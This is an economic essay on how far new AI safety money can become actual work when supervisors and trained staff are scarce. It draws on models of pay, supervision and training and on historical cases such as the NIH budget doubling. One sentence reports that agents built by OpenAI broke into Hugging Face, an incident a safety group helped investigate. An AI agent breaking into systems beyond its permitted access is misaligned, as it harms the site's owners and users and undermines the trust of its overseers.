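# Whether Funding Produces AI Safety Work When Trained Staff Are Scarce

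## What it means to absorb money, and how much AI safety has

AI safety is the effort to reduce the harm AI systems could do, from ordinary failures to the loss of human control over very capable systems. Philanthropists, governments and AI companies pay for it, and many philanthropists expect to have far more to spend from 2027 on. But someone has to decide where the money should go, hire people with it, supervise them, and see the work through until somebody else can use it. It is unclear how much safety work a large budget can buy when few people are trained for these jobs, which matters to anybody about to give.

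An imaginary research group of fifteen has three senior researchers, each of whom supervises four junior ones. Each person costs $300,000 a year, including salary, office and computing, so the budget is $4.5 million. A donor then triples it to $13.5 million. That would pay for forty-five people, but supervising them in the same way would take nine senior researchers, six more than the group has. It finds only one. She can supervise four more juniors, which brings the staff to twenty. Over the next full year they cost $6 million, and the other $7.5 million stays in the bank. The director could spend it anyway, on higher pay or on juniors whom nobody has time to supervise. The accounts would then show the money as spent, but it is much less clear that the group would produce more research.

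The supervision ratio is the number of juniors per supervisor, which is four in this group. The absorption rate is the share of the money available for a period that an organisation spends in that period, here 44%. If the new senior researcher came from another safety group, her hiring is a case of displacement, because the field as a whole has gained nobody. Whether better pay would have produced a second candidate depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage rise in the number of qualified people available when pay rises by 1%. Safety work, which the donor wanted, means completed research, testing, auditing or engineering that aims to reduce harm from AI systems, as distinct from the budget that funds it.

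The group lacks absorptive capacity. In the sense that matters for AI safety funding, this is how much additional money an organisation or field can turn into useful work in a given period. The period matters because a group that cannot triple in one year may be able to in four. Specialists in development aid use the term for how much more aid a ministry can turn into clinics or lessons before an extra dollar does almost nothing, and philanthropists use it in the same way. The term has a different meaning in research on innovation in firms. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used it in 1990 for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that a firm that does no research of its own learns little from other people's.

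Each additional dollar usually buys somewhat less than the last, though there is seldom a sharp limit on how much money a field can absorb. A lack of trained people is only one possible reason. Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost* gives an example from global health, where new donations could raise the cost of saving one more child's life from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more. Charities there buy the cheapest measures first, such as mosquito nets, and then move on to more expensive ones, such as malaria vaccines. Returns would fall in this way even with an unlimited supply of staff.

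### From a donor's account to a decision

Six steps lie between a donor's account and any effect on an AI system.

1. Allocation: whoever holds the money decides that some of it should go to AI safety.
2. Granting: a grantmaker, a person who finds, assesses and recommends projects for a funder, picks particular projects, and the funder pays for them.
3. Hiring: the organisation turns the grant into staff.
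4. Supervision: experienced people direct the new staff and catch their mistakes.
5. Completion: the staff finish a paper, a test, an audit or a piece of software.
6. Use: an engineer, a company board or a regulator decides something differently because of it.

In the simplest model, the tightest bottleneck determines a year's output. Doubling the grants does nothing if supervision was already the bottleneck, and excellent research changes nothing if no one with authority reads it. The bottleneck need not involve scarce experts. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, spent months looking for the barriers to rapid growth, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. One barrier was that recipients need a mobile phone to get the transfer, so the charity raised investment for a supply chain of handsets at about $15 each. Kumar Garg,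 whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, told the same reporter that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

An organisation is staff-constrained when hiring one more suitable person would add more work than spending the same money any other way. The invented group is clearly staff-constrained, because another senior researcher would cost $300,000 and allow it to take on four juniors whose salaries it can already pay. An organisation is funding-constrained when it has people and projects ready and lacks only the money. If the same group had vetted five good candidates before the grant arrived but couldn't pay them, it would have been funding-constrained, and the grant would have led to work within months.

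Many organisations are held back by something other than a shortage of money or talent. A testing group may have money and testers but no access to the model it wants to test. A company may have all three and give the work low priority. The need for independence can also lead an organisation to refuse funding. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives and has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). A donor who mistook any of these obstacles for a shortage of talent might fund a training programme that did not remove it.

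### Who pays and who does the work

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, pay for safety work with revenue and investors' money, and their own employees do much of it. They can also move people into safety work from other jobs. HeadTopics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said his company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects and was reassigning 100 more. Grantmakers play no part in such transfers, and totals of philanthropic spending don't include the salaries.

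Safety nonprofits depend largely on grants. One of them, Redwood Research, helped investigate how agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, attributes Redwood's capacity for this work to a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That funder began with the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 across all its causes, including global health and animal welfare. Longview Philanthropy and a few similar organizations advise other wealthy donors.

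Foundations and public research money support academic safety researchers at universities. Governments run public institutes that test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. An external evaluator is any organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. The term covers some nonprofits, the public institutes, and firms that work for a fee. An auditor is an external evaluator that judges the developer against a stated standard. An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with continuing access.

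### How much money there is

Philanthropy is the part of AI safety funding with a usable overall figure for 2026, though that figure is a rough guess posted on an online forum. It puts the year's giving to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion, with some $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving and $400 million from everybody else. The estimate uses a slightly narrow definition of AI safety, and a looser one would give a larger sum. The total has recently grown about 1.6-fold a year, and at that pace it triples in roughly two years and four months. An average safety nonprofit should therefore expect a problem close to the invented group's.

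The same author estimated that funding these nonprofits all the way to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would cost only about $7 billion in today's money. Spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows 1.6-fold annually, while money set aside for it doubles annually in well-chosen investments. Each year of work therefore costs 1.6/2 = 0.8 times as much in today's money as the year before, and with continuous growth the endless series adds up to 1.5/ln(2/1.6), or $6.7 billion. The result is unstable, as the author says. With 1.7-fold returns the sum is about $25 billion, and with returns of 1.6-fold or less it has no limit. Few investors double their money every year. But the growth figure matters more here than the returns, because it depends on how fast safety nonprofits can expand, which is their absorptive capacity. The author thinks they should already be spending more.

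Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its staff have promised far more to charity than the $1.6 billion a year that philanthropy gives to AI safety. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* dates the company's Nasdaq listing to 19 November 2026. The listing valued Anthropic at a record $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company has committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* values the fund at about $80 billion, employees' own pledges at about $23 billion, and the shares with which Anthropic will match those pledges at about $53 billion. Together, at slightly different share prices, these commitments total nearly $270 billion, or more than 160 years of AI safety philanthropy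 at the 2026 rate.

That comparison makes AI safety's position look better than it is, because the money is for charity in general. Coefficient Giving has raised its commitment to GiveWell, which supports global health charities, to $1 billion because it expects more donors for that kind of work. In a statement quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), Anthropic suggested large gifts to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to specific populations, and used the labour market as its example. The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, according to The News' *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*, so Anthropic can hold the shares there for years before any outside group receives money.

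The forum author guesses that about 7% of Anthropic, or $105 billion at the listing price, will go to good AI safety work. The estimate assumes that the founders own 10% of the company, 17% of which will go to such work, and that the staff own 24%, of which 14% will. Outside investors own the remaining 66%, and the author assumes that one in twenty of them is a safety philanthropist who will give 70% of their holding well. The author calls these quick guesses and asks readers not to rely on them. One reader of the post expected most of the donations to pay for inoffensive research that AI companies were already doing, in which case even a correct total would overstate the new work.

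The founders' and employees' pledges are also not binding, so their value depends on whether people follow through. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, though some could do so sooner. Under the prospectus schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, up to 316 million shares were released on the first trading day, for staff and directors other than the founders, and about 1.6 billion within 76 days. The largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the first-quarter results of 2027 or on the 180th day, whichever is earlier. The founders may then transfer up to 29% of their holdings, and the rest generally stays restricted until the third-quarter results or the 365th day.

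The OpenAI Foundation is another source of money besides Anthropic. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) put the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion in May. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving to all causes. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, has since projected about $40 billion a year, assuming both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares.

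*Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), a reply to Ransohoff from the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, compares the current excitement to that over the Giving Pledge and MacKenzie Scott's donations, and expects the new money, like them, to change less than forecast. Other critics of her essay argued that the capacity to absorb the money already exists. One pointed out that the United States has more than 1.5 million registered charities, most of them tiny, and that $50 billion would give 200,000 of them $250,000 each every year. That capacity may well exist for food banks, but it helps AI safety very little, because hardly any of those charities could test a language model or check somebody else's test.

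The promised wealth could also shrink before anyone gives it away. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the established safety funders also have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash would reduce their funds too. A nonprofit that hires staff in 2027 based on these pledges bears some of that risk.

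### How many people there are

There is no reliable 2026 count of the people who do AI safety work, partly because it is hard to decide whom to include. An engineer at Anthropic who moved to a safety project in the autumn counts if the test is her current work, but perhaps not if the test is her training. Many people in the field work on policy, security or running organisations, and one could reasonably include or exclude each of those groups.

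As a rough guide to scale, the $1.6 billion of philanthropic giving would employ about 5,300 people if all of it paid for staff at the invented group's $300,000 per person. The real number of people on grants is probably well below that, because grants also pay for large amounts of computing and some recipients have not yet spent what they received. Growing 1.6-fold in a year would then require up to 3,200 more people. With one supervisor for every four juniors, up to 640 of them would need to be able to supervise from the start.

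## Why extra money buys less work when trained people are scarce

If AI safety organisations tried to hire 3,200 more people within a year, most of the organisations would approach the same candidates. Some would offer higher pay, and the rest would have to match it or lose staff. Part of the new money would then pay people already in the field for work they were already doing. An organisation that avoids this bidding can still run short of supervisors, time to train people, or something else the work needs.

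### Higher pay instead of more staff

Spending on researchers equals their number times their average pay. If their number cannot change, a larger budget can only raise pay. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, used this arithmetic to criticize American tax credits and research grants, which encouraged firms to hire scientists but did little to train more of them. A single firm can usually use a grant to hire more researchers, but firms cannot all do this if the total is fixed. Romer asked where the US would find the roughly 500,000 additional workers, at $200,000 each, needed to raise research spending by 1% of GDP, which was about $100 billion at the time.

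In practice, higher pay attracts some extra people. Let B be the budget for staff, w the pay per person and L the number of people, so that B = wL. Suppose that L = A·w^e, where e is the supply elasticity and A is a constant that reflects the size of the field. Then w = (L/A)^(1/e), and substituting this into the budget equation gives B = A^(−1/e)·L^((1+e)/e). Headcount therefore grows as B^(e/(1+e)), and pay as B^(1/(1+e)).

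With e = 0.5, the exponents are 1/3 for headcount and 2/3 for pay, so doubling the budget multiplies headcount by 1.26 and pay by 1.59. In a field of 1,000 people earning $300,000 each, another $300 million adds 260 people, or one for every $1.15 million. The new hires earn about $476,000 each, and the rest of the money goes to raises for the original 1,000.

| Supply elasticity (e) | Headcount after the budget doubles | Pay after the budget doubles | Cost of each additional person, in multiples of the original pay |
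|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 2.00 times | nobody to hire |
| 0.5 | 1.26 times | 1.59 times | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.59 times | 1.26 times | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.74 times | 1.15 times | 1.3 |

Which row applies depends on how long the employer can wait. Within a month, e is close to zero because the only candidates are people who already have the skills and are willing to move. Within a year, some software engineers can retrain and some foreign specialists can get visas, and over five years students can choose the subject. If e were 0.5 in the first year and 2 in the fifth, the doubled budget would support 1.26 times the original staff at first and 1.59 times later, while pay would fall from 1.59 to 1.26 times its old level. Kuehn and Salzman say the early response is weak for engineers because their degree follows a demanding, tightly prescribed curriculum and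 firms cannot easily find substitutes for their skills. Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) found that a significant part of extra US government research spending went into higher wages.

Employers may not behave as the formula assumes. It gives everyone the same pay, but a group could offer more to newcomers alone. That would make each recruit cheaper, but only until existing staff learned that they earned less for the same job. A funder that pays a large share of the field's salaries could also refuse to bid them up. Salaries would then stay the same and the money would go unspent, so a shortage of people can lead to either rising salaries or a low absorption rate.

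The formula also treats all staff as equally good. According to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, employers facing a shortage may hire less talented or less qualified people, who may make more errors and need more oversight from managers. Headcount would then rise faster than the formula predicts, but useful work might not.

The budget also has to actually rise. A grant can replace money that the recipient would have found elsewhere, as Scott Wallsten, whom Romer cites, found for a federal programme of grants to small firms. A company can also relabel existing work as research or safety. In either case, pay and headcount may stay the same.

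Displacement makes the result look better to a single donor than it is for the field. Suppose one safety group employs 100 of the field's 1,000 people and a donor doubles its budget, which adds 10% to the field's total spending. With e = 0.5 and the same pay everywhere, salaries rise by 6.6%, and the group can afford about 188 people. But the field grows by only 32 people. More than 60% of the group's recruits come from other safety groups, whose unchanged budgets pay for fewer people at the higher salaries. The group could accurately report 88 hires to the donor, but that number is almost three times the field's gain.

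Hiring people away from other employers can still be a good use of money if the new employer makes better use of them. Romer doubts this defence of research grants because even their keenest supporters hesitate to claim that officials allocate researchers better than the market does. The defence is more plausible for AI safety, where few customers pay for the most useful projects, so market salaries are a poor guide to where people should work.

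Frontier AI companies can partly avoid this mechanism because they already employ many engineers outside safety. A company that moves 100 of them to safety, as Anthropic says it is doing, expands its safety staff without outbidding other employers. How much safety work those engineers do depends on how quickly they learn the new job and who teaches them.

### Supervision limits the rate of growth

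Edith Penrose, an economist, argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that existing managers limit how fast a firm can grow, though not how large it can eventually become. New managers have to learn how the firm works, and only the existing managers can teach them. Even an experienced manager hired from outside has not worked with her new colleagues before. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* explains that a firm that keeps growing fast becomes inefficient in its current operations, so a firm with foresight typically slows down after a burst of growth. Economists call this the Penrose effect.

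The imaginary group of fifteen grew only by finding a senior elsewhere, but a group can also promote its own juniors. A group with 10 seniors, each supervising 4 juniors, has 50 staff. If 15% of the juniors, or 6 people, become able to supervise within a year, the group will have 16 supervisors, who can direct 64 juniors, for a total of 80 staff. A tripled budget would pay for 150 people at the old salaries, so the group could use only about 53% of it.

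In the next table, the group accepts different supervision ratios from then on and can hire seniors from outside. Each cell shows how many staff the group could supervise after a year and the share of the tripled budget they would use.

| Juniors per supervisor | No outside seniors | 5 outside seniors | 10 outside seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 (43%) | 84 (56%) | 104 (69%) |
| 4 | 80 (53%) | 105 (70%) | 130 (87%) |
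| 6 | 112 (75%) | 147 (98%) | 150 (100%) |
| 8 | 144 (96%) | 150 (100%) | 150 (100%) |

If each supervisor takes 8 juniors instead of 4, each junior gets half as much attention and will probably take longer to become a supervisor. After the first jump in size, the group's yearly growth rate is the number of juniors per supervisor times the share of juniors who become supervisors each year. With 4 juniors per supervisor and a 15% share, the group grows 60% a year. If doubling the number of juniors to 8 halved the share to 7.5%, growth would still be 60%. The group would have gained one large intake, but each junior would get less supervision from then on.

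The same calculation shows that the limit is temporary. At 60% growth a year, the group can employ 80 people after one year and 128 after two, and it reaches 150 during the third. If only 5% of juniors became ready each year, growth would be 20% and tripling would take six years. The share of juniors who become ready is therefore at least as important as the size of the budget. A funder who asks an organisation only how many vacancies it has will not learn that share.

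The worked example also overstates how much the group can grow, because it leaves out the teaching time that Penrose stressed. Suppose a new junior takes twice as much of a supervisor's time in the first year as an established one. The 16 supervisors have time for 64 established juniors. The 34 juniors remaining from the original group fill 34 of those places, and the other 30 places are enough for only 15 newcomers. Total staff would be 65, and the group could use 43% of the tripled budget.

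Data on ordinary firms fit the idea, though they do not measure time spent teaching. Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, repeated an earlier Swedish study using data on Dutch firms, with 144,705 firms in the main regressions. They separated organic growth, in which a firm hires people itself, from growth through buying other firms. A firm whose organic growth was 10 percentage points higher in one year tended to grow about 4.4 points less in the next, after adjusting for size, age and other traits. Lai (2025), in *The Penrose Effect in a Global Semiconductor Industry*, studied 163 semiconductor firms and likewise reports that rapid expansion in one period may lead to stagnation in the next.

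Part of the Dutch result probably has causes unrelated to managers. A firm that filled its vacancies last year has fewer to fill this year. The statistical method also compares each firm with its own average over only about four observations, which tends to produce a negative link between one year's growth and the next even where none exists. The direction of the result supports Penrose, but 4.4 points probably overstates how much supervision slows growth.

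A group could try to get around the limit by taking on a whole team, which already has supervisors and is used to working together. In the Swedish data, firms that bought others grew faster organically soon afterwards. But Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found that acquisitions slightly reduced growth in the first year, and reduced it more for small and young firms. Acquisitions made two to four years earlier raised growth, and buying moderately related businesses helped most. If the pattern carries over to safety nonprofits, most of which are small, a merger would be a poor way to spend a tripled budget quickly but a reasonable way to be bigger in three years.

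Sending experienced people along with the money can also help. *The dynamics of Japanese firm growth in U.S. Industries* reports that Japanese firms were better able to keep growing in the United States from one period to the next when they sent more staff from home and when they had more experience before entering. A large safety organisation could lend two or three senior staff to a new one, although its own junior staff would lose their supervisors while they were away.

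Across the field, only senior people from outside AI safety raise the limit on supervision. Founding new organisations does not raise it, because each founder could have been supervising somewhere else. The limit would matter much less if new money went mainly to people who need little supervision, such as established professors who move into AI safety. It would also matter less if supervisors could spend more of their time supervising.

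### What compute and contractors can replace

Much safety research needs compute as well as people. Compute is time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Suppose that each researcher needs exactly one unit of compute and has no use for a second, which economists call fixed proportions. A team of 20 researchers with 20 units would then gain nothing from another 20 units unless it also hired more researchers.

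More often the two inputs can partly replace each other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they do so. It is the percentage by which employers change the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose staff S and compute C both start at 1 and output is Y = (0.7/S + 0.3/C)^(−1), which has an elasticity of 0.5. Doubling compute alone raises output from 1 to 1/(0.7 + 0.15), or 1.18, and even unlimited compute raises it only to 1/0.7, or 1.43. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes Y = S^0.7·C^0.3. Output then has no ceiling, but doubling it through compute alone takes about ten times as much compute.

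| How easily compute replaces staff | Output with twice the compute | With ten times | With no limit on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| Elasticity of 1 | 1.23 | 2.00 | no ceiling |
| Perfectly | 1.30 | 3.70 | no ceiling |

The weight of 0.3 on compute is illustrative, and the results depend on it. Romer reports that equipment made up 5% to 7% of American universities' research spending in the 1990s. With a weight of 0.06 and an elasticity of 1, doubling the equipment would add about 4% to output. Compute matters more than that to many AI safety teams, but much less to a group that works on policy or reads companies' safety reports. Romer adds that a funder who wants researchers to have more equipment should pay for it directly, because most of a general research grant goes to salaries.

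Compute can substitute for staff when a researcher has already decided what to run and more runs would improve the answer. A team that has written an automated test for deception can apply it to more models and scenarios without hiring. Extra compute also helps when researchers spend much of their time waiting for results. It helps little with choosing what to test or deciding whether an odd result reflects a real danger or a bug in the test.

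Contractors work best on tasks that someone can specify in advance and check easily, such as building software or running payroll. Hiring a contractor doesn't relieve a shortage of supervisors if the contractor needs as much of a senior researcher's attention as a new junior would. The same is true of using AI systems for research tasks.

The best use of contractors may be to free up supervisors' time. Suppose the 10 seniors in the earlier group spend 30% of their time on recruitment, fundraising and office matters, and contractors do half of that work instead. The seniors' time for research and supervision rises from 70% to 85%, an increase of about a fifth, which is equivalent to adding about two seniors. Many people outside AI safety have the skills the contractors would need.

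Employers in other technical fields regularly make such substitutions. *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes them giving some of the work of scarce PhD engineers to technicians with extra training, replacing labour with software when pay rises, and moving research abroad. These changes take time because someone must rewrite job descriptions and train the technicians. Like the supply of people, substitution is therefore likely to respond less in the first year of a surge than in the third.

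### Training can outlast the surge

When the United States founded NASA in 1958, demand for engineers rose much faster than universities could train them. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* describes what happens in such a market if students look only at current pay. At first the number of engineers hardly changes, so pay jumps and employers complain of a shortage. The high pay attracts more students, and when they graduate together about four years later, pay falls below its long-run level. People then talk of a glut, enrolment drops, and a milder shortage follows after another four years.

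American petroleum engineering went through something similar in the 2010s. JPT's *Dramatic Enrollment Shifts Plague Petroleum Engineering Programs* (2018) reports that undergraduate enrolment peaked at 11,474 in autumn 2014, when the oil price was already crashing. Enrolment was still 11,069 a year later and did not fall sharply until 2016. More than 2,000 people were due to graduate in each of the three academic years up to 2018, into an industry that had been laying off staff. By then professors were predicting the next shortage, and one data series included a projection of only 680 graduates for 2019–20.

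The boom also strained teaching. Penn State's petroleum department grew from 184 undergraduates in 2010 to 860 in 2014. At one point it had about 100 students per faculty member, though its chairman thought 20 was right. Oil companies made this worse by luring away current and would-be teachers with high pay, according to Inside Energy's *Falling Oil Prices Leave Petroleum Engineering Students Out In The Cold*. This displacement is particularly harmful because when a teacher leaves, the industry gains one engineer now but later loses the several that teacher would have trained.

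A similar mismatch could occur in AI safety. A donor who starts spending in 2027 and stops at the end of 2029 would have no money left when the first people from a three-year programme finished in 2030. Until then, the donor would have been paying higher salaries in a field that had barely grown. The new graduates would enlarge the field just after the number of jobs had fallen.

The cycle can be shorter or milder if students look ahead, and they seem to do so more than the simplest version assumes. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that engineering enrolment is "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects, and that a model in which students partly look ahead fits American data reasonably well. A sensible newcomer who sees many people already studying a subject expects competition and may choose something else. Immigration can also help, and it works faster than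 education, because an employer who can get a visa for a qualified engineer waits about a year at most. Romer's figures show that this response can be strong. Between 1986 and 1995, as American universities expanded their doctoral programmes in science and engineering, the yearly number of new PhDs who were not US citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000, while the number who were citizens rose only from about 8,000 to 10,000.

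The cobweb also depends on training taking a long time. Someone who has spent ten years in computer security may need only a few months to learn to test AI models, but someone starting a doctorate can't help an organisation that has to spend its budget next year. Donors can choose the kind of training to suit the length of the funding surge, and save part of the money to pay people when they finish.

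### How money builds capacity

The arithmetic so far takes the supply elasticity and the share of juniors who become supervisors as given. Critics of a go-slow approach can reply that both depend partly on what funders do. A field may have few supervisors because no one has ever paid for more, and a donor who waits for capacity to appear by itself could wait a long time. Romer himself came to a similar conclusion, that the US government should pay for the supply of scientists as well as the demand for them.

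Romer proposed training grants that rewarded universities for each additional science or engineering degree. He estimated that $1 billion a year, about $10,000 per extra graduate, would encourage them to produce the 100,000 more graduates a year that he thought the country needed. He also proposed fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, which students could take to any university. The government would offer them at random to some of the school-leavers who had passed an advanced calculus exam, so that it could test whether the fellowships worked. Supply had already grown a lot over two decades in Britain, where the share of 24-year-olds with a science or engineering degree rose from 2.9% in 1975 to 8.5% in the figures he had.

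Some obstacles to supply are cheap to remove. Romer's assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, and none gave details of graduates' salaries, even after a second request. Seven of ten business schools put such information in their application packs. Higher pay can attract only people who know about it, so publishing salaries and career outcomes might raise e.

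Long commitments can also attract people whom high pay alone would not. Suppose an engineer earning $250,000 could take a $300,000 safety job after a year of training on a $100,000 stipend. The training year costs her $150,000 in lost income. If the job lasts two years, her higher salary recovers only $100,000 of that, leaving her $50,000 worse off, so she may not apply. If it lasts five, she ends up $100,000 better off. A funder that guarantees five years of pay may therefore face a higher supply elasticity than one that renews its grants annually, though it gives up the freedom to stop funding sooner.

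In the first year, the group of 50 cannot fill 70 of the posts it has money for, which at $300,000 per person leaves $21 million it cannot use. Suppose that courses, more administrative help and paid time for teaching raised the share of juniors who become supervisors from 15% to 25%. The group's capacity would then double each year. After two years it could employ 200 people instead of 128, and the tripled budget would not pay for them all. A programme that achieved this might be worth the entire $21 million if the group could count on having the larger budget for several years.

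Even with enough money, a serious effort to train new supervisors reduces current research, because the people best able to train them are the existing supervisors. Training can also prepare people for the wrong jobs. As federal research money expanded American doctoral programmes, the number of recent science and engineering PhDs working in universities rose from about 17,000 in the early 1980s to 23,000 in 1995, but the number with faculty jobs stayed at about 8,500. Romer thought the programmes were preparing students mainly for university research when private employers also needed them. He also warned that universities paid for each degree might relabel courses or lower their standards, and suggested national exams as a check. An AI safety funder that paid for each graduate of a short course would run the same risk unless it tracked what graduates did afterwards.

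A limit on this year's hiring is a weak reason to withhold money, unless spending it quickly would do harm or the donor has a much better use for it in the meantime. It is a stronger reason to change what the money buys. If the donor can wait five years for results, training and long contracts deserve much of the money. If the donor thinks only the next two years matter, a three-year training programme is worth nothing. It would then be better to buy more compute, help for overloaded supervisors, and salaries high enough to attract experienced people from outside AI safety, even at $1 million or more for each additional person.

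## What happened when money arrived quickly in other fields

Governments and donors have often raised spending faster than the number of trained people could grow. For some of these surges, economists and auditors have traced how much of the money went to higher pay, how much went to new staff, and how much went unspent. The cases involve laboratories, health ministries, charities and the companies that certify medical devices. None closely matches AI safety, but they show how well the arithmetic holds up in practice.

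### Research money and engineers' pay

Goolsbee reached his conclusion about higher wages by comparing US government research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a regular government household survey. Pay rose with federal spending, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was most closely tied to defence. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) gives the period as 1968 to 1994 and adds that electrical, mechanical and metallurgical engineers gained too. Pay did not rise in the same way for civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. If a general boom in engineering had caused the raises, those groups should have received them too.

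Goolsbee calculated that conventional estimates of how well research policy works may be 30% to 50% too high, because they count higher pay as more research. If the usual method credits a programme with $100 million of extra research, the true figure would be roughly $67 million to $77 million. These numbers do not support the magazine article's claim that most of the money went into salaries.

The raises also affected employers that received no government money. A computer manufacturer had to pay more for electrical engineers because defence contractors wanted them, so it could afford less research. Goolsbee called this direct crowding out of private invention.

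More recent evidence points the other way. A study by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, used data on industries in several rich countries and on individual French firms. Governments may give research money to industries that are growing anyway, so the economists looked only at changes in funding that came from predicted shifts in defence research. A 10% increase in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research in the same industry or firm. Employment rose too, so higher pay did not explain the whole increase.

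Both findings can be true. An industry with a new defence contract can recruit from other industries or from abroad, so its staff can grow even if the world has no more engineers. The longer-run benefits of public research can also be large enough to outweigh a lot of waste. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined all significant post-war changes in the research budgets of five US agencies and estimated returns of 140% to 210% on non-defence research. If returns are anywhere near that high, a government should still fund research even when a third of the money goes into raises.

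### The doubling of the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of biomedical research. Between 1998 and 2003 Congress raised its annual budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion, and then almost stopped raising it. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) used this episode to warn Congress against doing the same for physics and engineering.

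The budget rose by 76% after adjusting for consumer prices, and by 66% after adjusting for an index of biomedical research costs, which rose somewhat faster. Research therefore became only about 6% more expensive relative to other goods, so higher prices took up a small part of the new money. Blume-Kohout and Clack report in *Are Graduate Students Rational* that the expansion raised both the relative wages of biomedical scientists and the number employed. They point out that a biomedical doctorate can take six years or more. Students who started one in 1998 because of the new money would have finished after the doubling was over.

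Laboratories grew mainly by hiring postdocs, recent PhDs on temporary contracts who do much of the practical work. The number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely changed. Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad, and about half of the foreign-born ones had trained outside the United States. This is what we would expect from the supervision arithmetic, though the imbalance began before the doubling. The number of postdocs per tenured life scientist rose from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999. A broader count that Freeman and Van Reenen also cite shows a much smaller difference, with postdocs growing by 18% during the doubling and senior faculty by 13%.

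The next table tracks applications to the NIH for new projects under its standard research grant, from both experienced scientists and first-time applicants.

| New projects | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Success rate at the first attempt | 18.7% | 17.0% | 7.9% |
| Average award | $217,348 | $345,426 | $359,911 |

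The total value of these awards slightly more than doubled from 1997 to 2003. The number of awards rose by 30% and their average size by 59%, so most of the growth came from larger grants. These figures alone do not show how much more research the money bought, because inflation explains some of the rise and a larger grant can pay for more staff, better equipment or higher salaries.

The NIH's budget then rose by only 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and hardly changed in the next two years. After adjusting for consumer-price inflation, it was 6.6% lower in 2007 than in 2004. The NIH made a fifth fewer awards for new projects in 2006 than in 2003, while scientists who feared for their laboratories submitted more applications. The number of principal investigators in the NIH's own laboratories fell by 9%.

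Freeman and Van Reenen explain why this was so hard on newcomers with a model that economists first used for factories and machines. The number of active scientists in year t is K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ)·K(t−1), where I(t) is the number who join that year and δ is the share who leave each year. In a field of 1,000 scientists of whom 5% leave each year, 50 newcomers a year keep the total steady. If the field adds 100 scientists a year for five years, it needs 150 newcomers in the first year and 170 in the fifth. If it then stops growing, at 1,500 scientists, it needs only 75 a year, a 56% drop in openings even though nobody has cut the budget.

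They also assume that faster growth is more disruptive. If the disruption in a year rises with the square of the number of scientists added, adding 500 over five years causes twice as much total disruption as adding them over ten. They therefore advise raising spending gradually.

It is hard to tell whether the doubling produced much science. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published. But some of the losers probably found money elsewhere, and a count of papers is a poor measure of their quality. Nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling, and Freeman and Van Reenen accept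 that it may have led to more and better science.

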